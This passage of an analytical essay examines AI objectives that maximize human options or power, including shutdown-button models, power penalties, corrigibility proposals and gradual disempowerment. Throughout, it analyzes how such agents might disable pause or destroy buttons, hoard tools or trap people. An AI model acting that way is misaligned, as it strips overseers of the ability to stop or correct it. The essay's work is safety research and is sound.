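The formula also penalizes adding people. Ten people with 4 bits each give a total of 0.68, and an eleventh person with 4 bits lowers it to 0.54. An agent that could influence how many people are born would have a reason to keep the number down. It would also be rewarded for a death if the person who died dropped out of the sum. Designers can prevent this by keeping the dead in the sum at 0 bits, but they still need a rule for people who don't exist yet. Heitzig and Potham note that population ethics and deciding who counts as human both become issues at this scale.

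Designers must also choose whether to combine power across people first or across time first. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power at each moment, then add up the moments. Suppose one of two people must have 1 bit each year while the other has 4. Their objective gives the same score whether the two take turns or the same person always has less, because each year's total is the same. They also describe the reverse order, which first calculates each person's power over a lifetime. With suitable settings, such as an inequality parameter of 2 between people and 1 between years, that version favors taking turns.

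### Who decides whose options count?

Every formula requires someone to specify whose options count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), an "altruistic" agent maximizes the empowerment of one other agent, and the designer has to specify which one. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues assume there is only one person, but note that their method could easily serve one chosen individual among many. They urge care in making that choice because power has historically been distributed unfairly.

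In practice, the person who buys or sets up an assistant usually makes the choice. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) examines language-model assistants that initially serve one user but come to affect other people. It uses the term *principal* for a user whose instructions and interests the assistant is supposed to represent. An assistant that books the last appointment at a clinic for its principal takes that option from a stranger who never used the assistant.

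The law offers some protection to people whose options the objective doesn't count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent that orders supplies for a company. Its orders affect the seller, the company's rivals and perhaps the safety of workers, none of whom agreed to let it act. Economists call such effects *externalities*. The usual remedies are to make the responsible party pay for the harm or to restrict what it may do, and neither requires measuring options in bits.

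But liability requires someone to trace the harm to whoever caused it. A bad order might result from a misleading web page, the search that found it, the model that relied on it and the company that let the agent buy things. Agents can also repeat a mistake much faster than people can, placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops them. These problems are a reason to include bystanders in the objective as well, so that the agent avoids at least some of the harm.

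### Reversing the sign

Someone can also use the same calculation to harm a chosen person. Myers and colleagues warn that changing a plus sign to a minus sign turns their assistant into one that minimizes a person's influence, and that people might use it against political opponents.

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) designed a video game enemy to gain options at the player's expense. It looked three steps ahead and chose actions that increased its own empowerment and reduced the player's. They gave it no instructions about how to fight. On a platform surrounded by lava, it moved close to the player to restrict their movement. When the designers let it push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every way back.

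The designers then gave the character the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, then healed them whenever they were about to die, keeping them alive but too weak to escape. A living player gave the character something to influence. When the designers put less weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die. In another level, it used distant switches to fire traps as the player walked past.

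These demonstrations used a small game in which a program could calculate every possibility. They show that an agent can hold someone back effectively without knowing what that person is trying to do. Measures of options don't require that knowledge, which makes them useful for assistance but also for harassment or repression.

A hostile designer might be able to hold a rival back without reversing the sign of the objective. It could be enough to choose a user who gains when the rival loses and to leave the rival out of the objective. The assistants in the hallway trapped bystanders even though their objective had no term for reducing anyone's options.

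## Does serving human options give the agent reasons to gain control?

An agent needs some power to give people options, even if it counts the right people and weighs them fairly. Suppose a robot opens one locked door a day for the people in a building. In ten days, it opens ten doors. If it instead spends the first day cutting a master key that lets it open three doors a day, it opens 27. The master key gives people more places to go, but it also gives the robot more control over the doors.

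Survival and knowledge matter for the same reason, since a robot can't open a door if it is wrecked or doesn't know the door exists. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to "protect its own existence and functionality", and they list this alongside accepting correction and managing resources fairly. The equivalent list in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* also included not disempowering humans "by definition", which the 2026 list leaves out.

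Measuring options in bits weakens the incentive to gather resources, because each further bit requires twice as many new goals as the one before, but the agent never has enough. A short time horizon helps more. A robot that cared only about today would open a door instead of cutting a key, though it would also ignore any damage that appears later.

Philosophers dispute how much the general argument about power-seeking predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that neither the informal argument nor the theorems establish a claim strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. These doubts matter less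 for an agent designed to preserve human options, because its designers know its objective and can calculate which kinds of control serve it.

### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham did this calculation for an agent that people can switch off. In their model, one person can pursue various goals with or without a robot's help. The robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either one. It can resume helping after a pause, but not after being destroyed. The robot assumes that at each step the person will keep it paused with probability *p* and destroy it with probability *q*, if the buttons work.

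The pause and destroy buttons are options too, and each adds one bit to the person's power, so the robot has a reason to keep both working. But Heitzig and Potham find that for most settings the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. Destroying the robot would deprive the person of its help at every later step, which usually outweighs the extra bit, while a pause interrupts that help only for a while.

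The robot also disables the pause button if it expects the person to use the button too often, or if the person depends too much on the robot. In one simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the button working only if *p*, the probability that the person will use it, is below about 1/11, or 9%.

That figure is too generous. The paper's appendix calculates the cost of each moment by raising the person's number of bits to a negative power. The objective in the main text instead raises 2 to minus the number of bits, so every lost bit doubles the cost. Applied directly, with its inequality settings at 1, that objective leads a robot with a disabled destroy button to leave the pause button working only if:

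$$\gamma_r\,p\,(2^{d}-1)<1$$

Here *d* is the number of bits the robot's help adds, and γ_r is the robot's discount rate. With γ_r at 0.99, as in the simulation, the limits are:

| Bits the robot adds | Increase in the person's goals | Most pausing the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | any amount |
| 2 | 4 times | 34% of the time |
| 3 | 8 times | 14% |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.1% |

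So the robot in the simulation would accept about a hundredth as much pausing as the paper reports. A robot that adds only one bit never disables its pause button. But if the person rarely pauses it, it disables the destroy button unless the chance that the person will press that button is below about 0.17% per step.

The person in this model presses buttons at random, and no press ever prevents an accident. Real people usually stop a machine because something has gone wrong, so a robot that treated a press as a warning would have a better reason to leave the button alone. A robot that doesn't will tolerate the button or not depending on its own estimate of how much it helps. People particularly need to be able to stop an overconfident robot, but one that wrongly believes it adds five bits will disable the pause button if it expects to be paused more than 3.3% of the time.

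The limit can also tighten even if the robot's behavior doesn't change. If people stop carrying their own keys because the robot opens every door, they can do less without it, and *d* goes up. When *d* rises from 2 to 5, the acceptable share of pausing falls from 34% to 3.3%.

Heitzig and Potham's proof assumes a robot that always takes its best action. A soft maximizer would sometimes leave the destroy button working, but only because it picks worse actions some of the time.

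### Power as a by-product

An agent can also gain power without trying to. Heitzig and Potham call this *inadvertent power seeking*. Their example is a robot that does research and tells a person everything it finds. If the robot can understand some findings that the person can't, it gains more from the research than the person does.

Suppose a person can currently reach 16 goals, and the robot can choose between two projects. The first would let the person and the robot each reach 32 goals. The second would let the person reach 34 and the robot 4,096. The objective scores the second project about 0.09 bits higher because the person could reach 34 goals instead of 32. It doesn't count the robot's advantage of nearly seven bits over the person. Heitzig and Potham want their agent to manage the balance of power between humans and AI, but their formula includes only human power.

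They doubt that this is necessarily a problem. In a footnote, they call it debatable whether a power-seeking robot does any harm if its power grows along with people's. This view has some merit, since patients are better off with doctors who know far more than they do, and few would want a less knowledgeable doctor just to be more equal.

But the patient can see another doctor, and a medical board can take away a license. The robot's power is harmless only while the robot pursues the right objective and its measure of human power is accurate. If either condition fails, the robot still has the power it gained. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss important aspects of power, and they suggest that an agent could plan for the possibility of its own corruption.

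### Tools that the agent keeps

A person may have an option independently, or only because an obedient agent will act on request. Heitzig and Potham's measure barely distinguishes between these cases, as the following example (not taken from any of the papers) shows.

A robot has a set of tools. If it hands them over, the person can reach 8 goals alone, which is 3 bits of power. If it keeps the tools and does what the person asks, its greater skill lets the person reach 16 goals, which is 4 bits. But if the robot breaks down, refuses a request or loses its connection to the company that runs it, the person can reach only 2 of those 16 goals.

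Let *f* be the chance of failure. Leaving out discounting, the person can reach 2 goals for certain and 14 with probability 1 − *f*. With the exponent ζ at 2, handing over the tools scores higher only if:

$$8>2+14(1-f)^2$$

This is true when *f* is above about 35%.

| Chance that the robot fails | Power if the robot keeps the tools | Power if it hands them over |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 bits | 3 bits |
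| 5% | 3.87 bits | 3 bits |
| 10% | 3.74 bits | 3 bits |
| 20% | 3.45 bits | 3 bits |
| 35% | 2.98 bits | 3 bits |
| 50% | 2.46 bits | 3 bits |

A robot that fails one time in five would still keep the tools. As it becomes more reliable, it has less reason to hand anything over. It also has to estimate its own chance of failure, and a robot that planned to obey would see little risk of its own disobedience.

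Other settings shift the threshold. With ζ at 10, which puts much more weight on reliability, it falls to about 8%. It also falls if the robot measures power after everyone knows whether it has failed, because Heitzig and Potham's full objective gives extra weight to outcomes that leave people with little power. With that objective's parameters set to 1, the threshold in this case is one in seven, or about 14%. No setting changes the result for a robot that is certain it won't fail.

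This follows from one of the requirements Heitzig and Potham set, consequentialism. A person's capability to reach a goal may depend only on how likely each course of events is, given how the person, the robot and everyone else will act. So who holds the tools can matter only if it changes those probabilities. If a perfectly reliable robot could serve exactly 8 goals, keeping the tools and handing them over would score the same.

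The conflict disappears if the robot can copy the tools. It can then keep one set and give the person another, so the person can reach 16 goals with its help and 8 without it. With a 10% chance of failure, that gives them 3.86 bits, compared with 3.74 if the robot keeps the only set. Heitzig and Potham also expect their agent to teach people useful skills, which it can do without losing those skills itself.

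### When do human and AI power compete?

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) measured how a simulated human's power varied with a simulated AI's in a small maze. Like Turner and colleagues, they treated power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The human first learned to pursue many random goals while the AI moved at random. Then the human stopped learning, and the AI learned to pursue its own random goals, which were unrelated to the human's.

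For every pair of positions the two could occupy, a program calculated how much power each had. Harris and Suo then computed the correlation between the two figures. A positive correlation would mean that positions good for one tend to be good for the other. All four results were negative:

| Planning horizon | The two can share a square | They block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
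| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Even when they could walk through each other, the AI could affect the human, because each one's reward depended on where both of them stood. Blocking gave the short-sighted players a shared interest in keeping apart, because both lost power when they stood next to each other. But the far-sighted AI had the most power when the human was in a dead-end corridor and it could reach the exit in time to shut them in. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor γ rose above about 0.9.

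The corridor resembles the hallway where assistants trapped bystanders, but here the AI was not helping anyone. It had more ways to reach its own goals when it could control where the human went. Harris and Suo also report that the two kinds of power rise and fall together when the goals are identical, and that making the goals more similar reduces the competition. They describe their results as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

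An agent that serves human options falls between these cases because its objective depends on people's power but doesn't match any particular person's goals. The maze experiments therefore don't show how the agent's power would vary with people's power. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 training run could have provided some evidence, since the robot fetched a key and opened a door, but the paper reports only the effect on the person's power.

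Some competition is unavoidable when two parties try to influence the same thing. If a person and a robot choose their actions *A_H* and *A_R* independently, the information those choices carry into a shared outcome *S* has a fixed limit:

$$I(A_H;S)+I(A_R;S)\le H(S)$$

A thermostat with four settings has at most 2 bits of uncertainty. If the person's choice always determines the setting, their influence is 2 bits and the robot's is zero. Salge and Polani found the same kind of competition for influence over a robot's stopping distance. The person and the robot can both gain influence when there is more to influence, for instance if someone installs a second thermostat in another room.

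The limit doesn't apply in the same way when the robot follows instructions, because its actions then depend on the person's. In the tools example, the person can get any of 16 outcomes by asking, and the robot could bring about any of the same 16 without the person. Each has 4 bits of power, but the person's 4 bits depend on the robot choosing to obey.

### Options at someone else's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom is *non-domination*, meaning that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master may spend every day as they please, but only because the master lets them. Similarly, the person who relies on the robot has 14 of their 16 options only as long as the robot allows it. A more reliable robot makes those options more useful, but on Pettit's account it doesn't make the person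 any freer.

The result changes if we measure the person's power assuming that the robot behaves as badly as it can. If the robot keeps the tools, the person can reach only 2 goals, or 1 bit. If it hands them over and can't take them back, the person can reach 8 goals, or 3 bits. Handing them over therefore scores higher, however reliable the robot is. The 2025 paper makes this kind of worst-case assumption only to predict how people will act. It measures their power using what the robot will actually do.

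A defender of obedient agents could reply that an elevator doesn't dominate its passengers, even though they depend on it to reach the tenth floor, because it has no will and can't decide to keep them out. A robot that has bound itself to follow instructions is closer to an elevator than to a kind master, and Heitzig and Potham's theory gives the agent a reason to bind itself. But the reply works only if the commitment really takes away the robot's ability to refuse.

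The discretion may also belong to a company. In a debate about personalized AI advisors, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz warned that they could manipulate their users where power is unequal. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replied that his proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if they honor it. Pettit's concern is with anyone who is free not to honor it, which includes a company that can change an advisor's instructions overnight, even if it never does.

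### Losing control when no agent seeks it

People might lose control even to assistants that don't seek power. Mitelut and colleagues (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can follow people's intentions perfectly while changing those intentions. Drawing on Pettit and Amartya Sen, they define agency as the ability to choose goals that further one's well-being, free from domination and with the means to achieve them. They don't object to power-seeking in itself and think it may be useful for some tasks, as long as people don't lose their agency as a result.

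In the simulation, a simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions whose values drift at random but which are equally good in the long run. An AI with perfect knowledge of those values suggests the best action at each step and raises its value by 1/200 as much as the random changes. After 10,000 steps, the simulated person was increasingly likely to choose just one of the four. The result was similar when the AI knew only the person's initial values.

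Such a small push can matter because it keeps going in the same direction. If the random changes are independent steps of size 1, they mostly cancel out and typically leave a value about 100 from where it began, while the AI's nudges add up to 50 if it favors the same action throughout. The simulated person also earned much more reward with the AI than without it, so they would have had little reason to complain.

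All four actions remained available, so if each leads to a different outcome, the person's empowerment is still 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure wouldn't fall either, unless the habit made the person worse at pursuing other goals. Effective empowerment would drop toward zero, as it does for anyone whose choice is predictable. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment would therefore have a reason to avoid narrowing people's habits, but it might also have a reason to keep them from settling on something they like.

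The simulation shows that this can happen if an AI's suggestions change what people value, but it doesn't measure how strongly real suggestions do so. In the Claude.ai conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, assistants most often distorted people's beliefs by validating what they already thought, and less often by inventing facts. Users most often sought out the distortion and built on it, and it usually grew during the conversation. An assistant could produce this pattern without wanting control.

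Mitelut and colleagues propose calculating an action's effect on human agency separately from its reward and penalizing actions that remove goals from a person's future. A commenter objected that people already value having choices, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn this. The author replied that values are flexible and biology sets no firm limit on how far they can narrow. Learned values are therefore a poor safeguard against an AI that influences them.

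Their broader conclusion is harder to reconcile with non-domination. They argue that designers should remove as much live human feedback as possible from safety evaluations and have highly capable AI systems judge the effects of their own actions. This would prevent an AI from passing an evaluation by changing what the evaluators want, but it would also leave people's agency at the discretion of the system meant to protect it.

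### When society needs people less

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a loss of control that doesn't depend on any one assistant. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and they largely fund consumer spending, which makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, companies no longer need workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters.

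This can happen without any AI seeking power. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes them more dependent before the AI arrives. In the two-button model, this would reduce what people can do without the robot and make the robot less willing to accept a pause.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs. In *relative disempowerment*, they may stay wealthy but lose their influence over the economy's direction. A measure of individual options could count relative disempowerment as progress. If everyone can reach 32 goals instead of 16, each person's score rises by one bit, even if nobody can any longer change a law or stop a construction project.

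The score would reflect that loss if the list included goals that people can reach only together. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that designers could calculate the power of groups as well as individuals, but they don't develop the idea. Even then, an agent serving one company might help it replace its workers because a competitor has done so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough.

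Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account leaves out opposition. It includes only feedback loops that make the problem worse, but people have historically organized against new technologies and changed their course. People's beliefs about a technology can matter as much as its effects, just as a rumor can make a sound bank fail. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to provoke political conflict, possibly before the AI itself has much effect.

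Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think the same pressures would weaken it. Companies that profit from replacing people can use some of that profit to influence politicians and public opinion. History is also less reassuring than it looks, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička's criticism is strongest for the early stages, when people can still use that leverage to slow the change or set terms.

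In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson raises a different objection, that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily a loss. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might increase people's effective control by handling complex problems better. In the tools example, this is the difference between 16 goals and 8. Keeping that advantage depends on people being able to take the decisions back. A city that lets an AI run its water supply for twenty years may get cleaner water and fewer leaks, but it may no longer have engineers who know how to run the pumps.

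## Can an agent guard human options while staying weak itself?

In the tools example, the robot keeps its tools because it expects to go on working and obeying. Designers could change that expectation, penalize the robot for holding power, or give something else priority over its objective. Each approach weakens some of the robot's reasons to gain control but can fail in a different way.

### Planning to fail

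Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot's model of the world include a fixed chance that the robot will break down at any step, temporarily or permanently. This should discourage plans that make people depend on the robot. They want the chance to exceed 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is the robot's discount rate, so a robot with γ_r = 0.99 would assume a risk of more than 1% per step. Because the chance is fixed, the robot can't lower it by protecting itself.

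The person in the tools example can reach 16 goals with the robot's help and 2 without it, or 8 if the robot hands over the tools. With the full objective's settings at 1, each moment with *k* goals within reach adds a penalty of 1/*k*. The robot then hands over the tools only if it expects the person to spend more than one-seventh of the future without its help, with later steps discounted.

| Assumed chance of breakdown per step | Share of the future without help, if each breakdown lasts one step | Share if the first breakdown is permanent |
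|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 83% |
| 15% | 15% | 94% |

If breakdowns are brief, a robot that expects to fail 5% of the time still keeps the tools. If they are permanent, the risk builds up, and 0.2% per step is enough to stop the robot from keeping the tools. So Heitzig and Potham's assumed 1% risk works in this example only if the robot expects breakdowns to last.

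This pessimism also discourages useful work. With an assumed risk of 1% per step, the robot expects to last about 100 steps, so it will avoid long projects that only it can finish, even if it actually runs for years. The hedge can also fail if the assumed risk applies to this robot but not to other machines. The robot will then treat a second robot as perfectly reliable, and may build a successor and give it the tools instead of giving them to the person.

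Heitzig and Potham also describe a hedge against the robot turning hostile. The robot assumes that at each step it has a small chance of becoming permanently corrupt and then trying to minimize human power. A robot that plans for this should prefer to leave people with things it couldn't take back later. It would also have a reason to give them a destroy button it can't disable, which it otherwise tends to withhold.

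But their method has a scaling problem. It reverses the sign of human power once the robot is corrupt, and of the long-term total at the moment of corruption. With γ_r at 0.99, a person who can always reach 16 goals under a loyal robot adds a penalty of 100/16, or 6.25. A person left with one goal forever under a hostile robot should add a penalty of 100. The two reversals turn this 100 into 1/100, so the loyal robot gives a hostile future a far smaller penalty than its own continued service. Designers could avoid this by predicting the hostile behavior separately and scoring its results in the ordinary way.

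Even with that correction, the hedge has little effect on a robot that is already very strong. If a hostile version could take the tools back whenever it liked, handing them over now wouldn't protect anyone. Heitzig and Potham report no tests of either hedge.

### Charging the agent for its power

Another approach subtracts a charge for power from the reward. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much one agent could hurt another by acting as badly as possible for a single step:

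$$\text{power of } j \text{ over } i = \text{expected reward of } i - \text{expected reward of } i \text{ if } j \text{ makes its worst move now}$$

Each agent then maximizes its task reward minus λ times the power its teammates have over it. In one small game, a player chooses between a risky move worth 3 points, which lets the other player cancel all of them, and a safe move that is always worth 2. The risky move scores 3 − 3λ, so the safe one is better when λ is above 1/3.

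Li and Dennis penalize agents for being vulnerable to teammates, but designers could also penalize a robot for its power over people. If the robot keeps the tools, the person has 4 bits of power, which the robot can cut to 1 bit by refusing to help. If it hands them over, the person has 3 bits that the robot can't reduce. Keeping the tools scores 4 − 3λ, against 3 for handing them over, so the robot hands them over when λ is above 1/3, as in the game.

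Li and Dennis prove that penalizing power at rate λ is equivalent to assuming a probability λ that a teammate will be hostile for one step. The penalty is therefore closely related to the assumed failures in Heitzig and Potham's hedge, and a small λ fails for the same reason. Unlike the hedge, the penalty lets designers set λ high without giving the robot false beliefs about its own reliability.

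The main experiments used a version of Overcooked with two artificial cooks. One could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient in a pot ruined the soup. Each cook had a private pot, and they shared a closer one in the middle. The most productive plan had one cook use the shared pot, which made nine soups but let the other cook spoil some of them. Using only the private pots made eight.

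| Training | Reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pots, no charge | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary pots, λ = 0.25 | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive mixtures, no charge | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive mixtures, λ = 0.0001 | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the explosive version, mixing the two ingredients subtracted 100,000 points. Both penalties lowered the reward by about a tenth. The cooks' power over each other fell by about 60% with ordinary pots and by more than 99% in the explosive version.

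Li and Dennis also tried a simpler method, which occasionally let a hostile player choose a cook's move during training. In the explosive kitchen, the cooks kept nearly all of the reward but could still cause explosions. Hostile moves were so rare that training gave an unreliable signal about them. A robot trained on Heitzig and Potham's hedge might have the same problem if it only samples rare breakdowns instead of calculating their effects directly.

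The penalty must also apply in every situation, including ones that arise only after someone has misbehaved. If it applies only at the start, an agent that sees a teammate turn hostile will treat the danger as over and trust that teammate more.

Looking only one step ahead misses slow takeovers. A robot that needs ten steps to lock everyone in may have little power at any single step, and Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work. Power over someone also means being able to make a difference to them, so the penalty on the robot's power falls to zero once it has locked every door and thrown away the keys, because none of its moves can then make things worse. Designers would still need a separate penalty for the options people lost.

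### A floor under human options

An agent could also do an ordinary job while keeping human options above a minimum. Heitzig and Potham's limit on reducing total human power is a floor of this kind. With the settings used above, it permits an action only if:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{u\ge 1}\gamma_r^{\,u-1}\,2^{-P(s_u)}\right]\le\frac{2^{-P(s_0)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

*P* is total human power in bits, *s₀* is the present state and *s_u* is the state *u* steps later. The left side is the expected cost of the future, and the right side is what that cost would be if nothing changed. Once people are above the floor, the agent gains nothing by raising their power further, so protecting their options gives it no reason to collect more keys, though it may still want keys for its own job.

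Suppose a person can reach 16 goals today, which sets the limit at 6.25 when γ_r is 0.99. A bus line will close tomorrow, leaving them with 12. The expected cost is then 8.33 whatever the robot does, so even doing nothing breaks the rule. Designers would need another rule for these cases.

The rule may also leave the robot only one permitted action, which could be drastic. If taking control of the bus company were the only way to keep the buses running, the rule would require the robot to do it. A floor based on today's options can therefore push an agent toward taking control whenever circumstances are getting worse.

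A different problem arises when the person's options are growing. If a new bus line is about to raise the person's total to 32 goals, the expected cost is only 3.13. The robot could then take away half of those goals and still stay within the limit.

Comparing the results of the agent's action with those of inaction avoids both problems, because doing nothing is always permitted and the agent can't use up gains that would have happened anyway. But as with losses-only penalties, the agent has no duty to stop losses that other people cause.

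### Putting the off switch first

None of these designs guarantees that people can stop the robot. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives that ability priority by ranking five separate scores:

- waiting for a person's approval
- keeping the off switch working
- telling the truth
- avoiding side effects, with a version of attainable utility preservation
- doing the task

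In the basic game, the assistant can act at once, wait for approval or turn itself off. Waiting scores 1 and the other two score −1. This score has so much weight that no combination of lying, side effects and success at the task can make up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits. By contrast, Heitzig and Potham's robot disables a button when it estimates that its help is valuable enough.

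This doesn't ensure that the assistant does any good. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible and still harmful, or beneficial but not corrigible. The five scores guarantee a benefit only if shutdown does no harm on average and the overseer switches the assistant off whenever the evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown. Shutting down in the middle of a task isn't always safe, and real overseers miss things.

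The guarantee for agents that act over many steps doesn't cover agents that plan ahead, because it holds only if they heavily discount future rewards. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights. But one of those margins is at most the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of the combined total. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one.

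Someone might also hack an agent and change its scores. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. An agent might misbehave only after some other program finishes, and no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will finish. Overseers can check behavior over a limited number of steps, but they would have to keep checking.

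Other researchers try to make corrigibility compatible with a useful goal. Hudson (2025) points out that an AI with a partly learned goal often has an incentive to resist further training, because a later version might pursue something else. Hudson proposes a transformation intended to remove that incentive while keeping the AI competitive with systems that aren't corrigible.

### Making correction the only goal

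*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) goes further and drops the separate task goal. The AI's overriding aim is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it, and any task it does serves that aim. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that if an AI balanced corrigibility against other goals, those goals would give it reasons to resist correction.

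Harms has given several reasons why this differs from maximizing human power in general. One concerns a queen whose servants read her body language and always bring her favorite food, whatever she orders. She gets what she wants, but Harms considers her powerless because her orders have no effect. A corrigible servant would respond to what she says and let her correct its mistakes.

Manipulation is another reason, because an AI that only maximized someone's power might replace their values with ones that were easier to act on. Harms therefore tried multiplying the person's gain in power by a measure of how close their values stayed to what they would have been without the AI's influence. But this would also discourage the AI from discussing philosophy with the person, and could stop it from protecting them against manipulation by other people.

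Harms later found a worse flaw in the definition of power. The definition compares two cases in which a person holds values B. It takes how well the world fits a different set of values, A, when the person's orders express A, and subtracts how well the world fits A when the orders express B. Suppose a good result is worth 1, an irrelevant one 0 and a ruined world −1. An AI that always obeys scores 1 − 0 = 1. An AI that obeys only when orders conflict with the person's real values, and otherwise ruins the world, scores 1 − (−1) = 2. Because people's orders usually match their values, this second AI would ruin the world almost every time.

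Harms discarded the formula but still favors the general approach, which has had almost no testing. The page for Harms's October 2025 interview with Wilbin lists no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test the approach in practice.

Manipulation is a problem for human-power objectives too. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's goals are not fully settled and others can change them, so it is hard to draw a principled line between advice and manipulation. An assistant that warns a person about a dangerous job may change what they want as much as one that frightens them out of taking it.

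A corrigible agent need not be weak, either. It might command a fleet of robots and still stop when its designated users tell it to. Those users would then have great power over everyone else, who would have no way to correct the agent.

### Written rules for current models

Some developers use plain-language rules instead of a formula. Anthropic's constitution tells its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when they disagree with it, and not to seek power in unauthorized ways. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

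A model that followed such rules would leave its off switch alone without calculating how much its help was worth. The rules can also cover things that are hard to measure, such as misleading a supervisor. But the model has to interpret words like "undermine" and "unauthorized", much as Asimov's robots had to interpret "harm". Training also has to make the model follow the rules under pressure.

Nayebi objects to training methods that combine all such norms into one learned score, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. A single score doesn't guarantee that the model will obey when obedience conflicts with the task. Ranking the written rules doesn't solve this unless the trained model preserves the ranking.

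### Who protects people from everyone else?

A weak agent may leave people's options alone but be unable to stop others from taking them. If an intruder starts changing the locks in a building, a robot without keys can call for help, but it can't reopen the doors. A robot strong enough to overpower the intruder could also lock people in.

Suppose a person can reach 16 goals. With probability *t*, an intruder will leave them with 2. A strong guardian always stops the intruder, but it turns hostile with probability *h* and then leaves the person with only one. If each outcome again costs one divided by the number of goals, the guardian is worth having when:

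$$\frac{1-h}{16}+h<\frac{1-t}{16}+\frac t2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h<\frac{7}{15}\,t$$

If the chance of an intruder is 10%, the guardian's chance of turning hostile must be below about 4.7%. The limit is lower than 10% because a hostile guardian can do more damage than an intruder. This calculation covers only one building. Intruders usually strike one place at a time, but guardians that run the same software could all turn hostile at once.

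Dividing the guardian's power is one compromise. Li and Dennis point to the US government, whose three branches are meant to keep any one from becoming too strong. Two robots could each hold one of two keys needed to open a door. If each has an independent 5% chance of turning hostile, the chance that both do is 0.25%. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of breaking down, the chance that at least one does rises to 9.75%, and the door may stay shut in an emergency. If both robots share a flaw, dividing the keys offers much less protection against abuse.

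A very weak agent may not be able to protect its own corrigibility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to an agent so that it won't resist when authorized people change its goals. The proofs cover a large set of worlds without hostile forces, where the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. In a hostile world, an attacker may be strong enough to break the layer. A robot that can't stop a thief from reprogramming it won't protect its owner for long, even if it accepts the owner's corrections.

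People can sometimes do without a strong guardian if they keep the means of protection themselves. A robot might warn residents about the intruder, give them a spare set of keys, and let them decide whether to act. This works against slow threats that people can understand, but waiting for approval during an attack that unfolds in seconds could mean losing the options the robot was supposed to protect.

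### Does the agent stay careful?

An agent that values only human options lacks the general caution that comes from protecting its own options. It has a reason to protect a vase, a well or a bridge only if its model predicts that people could lose something if the object were destroyed.

Heitzig and Potham list the level of detail in the robot's world model as a possible source of error. Suppose the model records whether a well contains water but not whether the water is clean. Poisoning the well then changes nothing the robot can measure. More detail would help, but designers can't include every feature someone might one day care about.

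A robot can also accept permanent harm if the harm comes late enough. Suppose it makes one decision a day, with γ_r at 0.99. It can give a person 17 places to go instead of 16 for a year, but afterward the person will have only 8, permanently. A day a year from now counts for about 2.6% as much as today. The total penalty over all future days is 6.25 if the robot leaves things alone and about 6.05 if it makes the change, so it makes the change.

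With γ_r at 0.999, the agent would refuse, because the losses become 62.5 and about 105. But being this patient also gives it a stronger reason to gather tools and influence before helping anyone.

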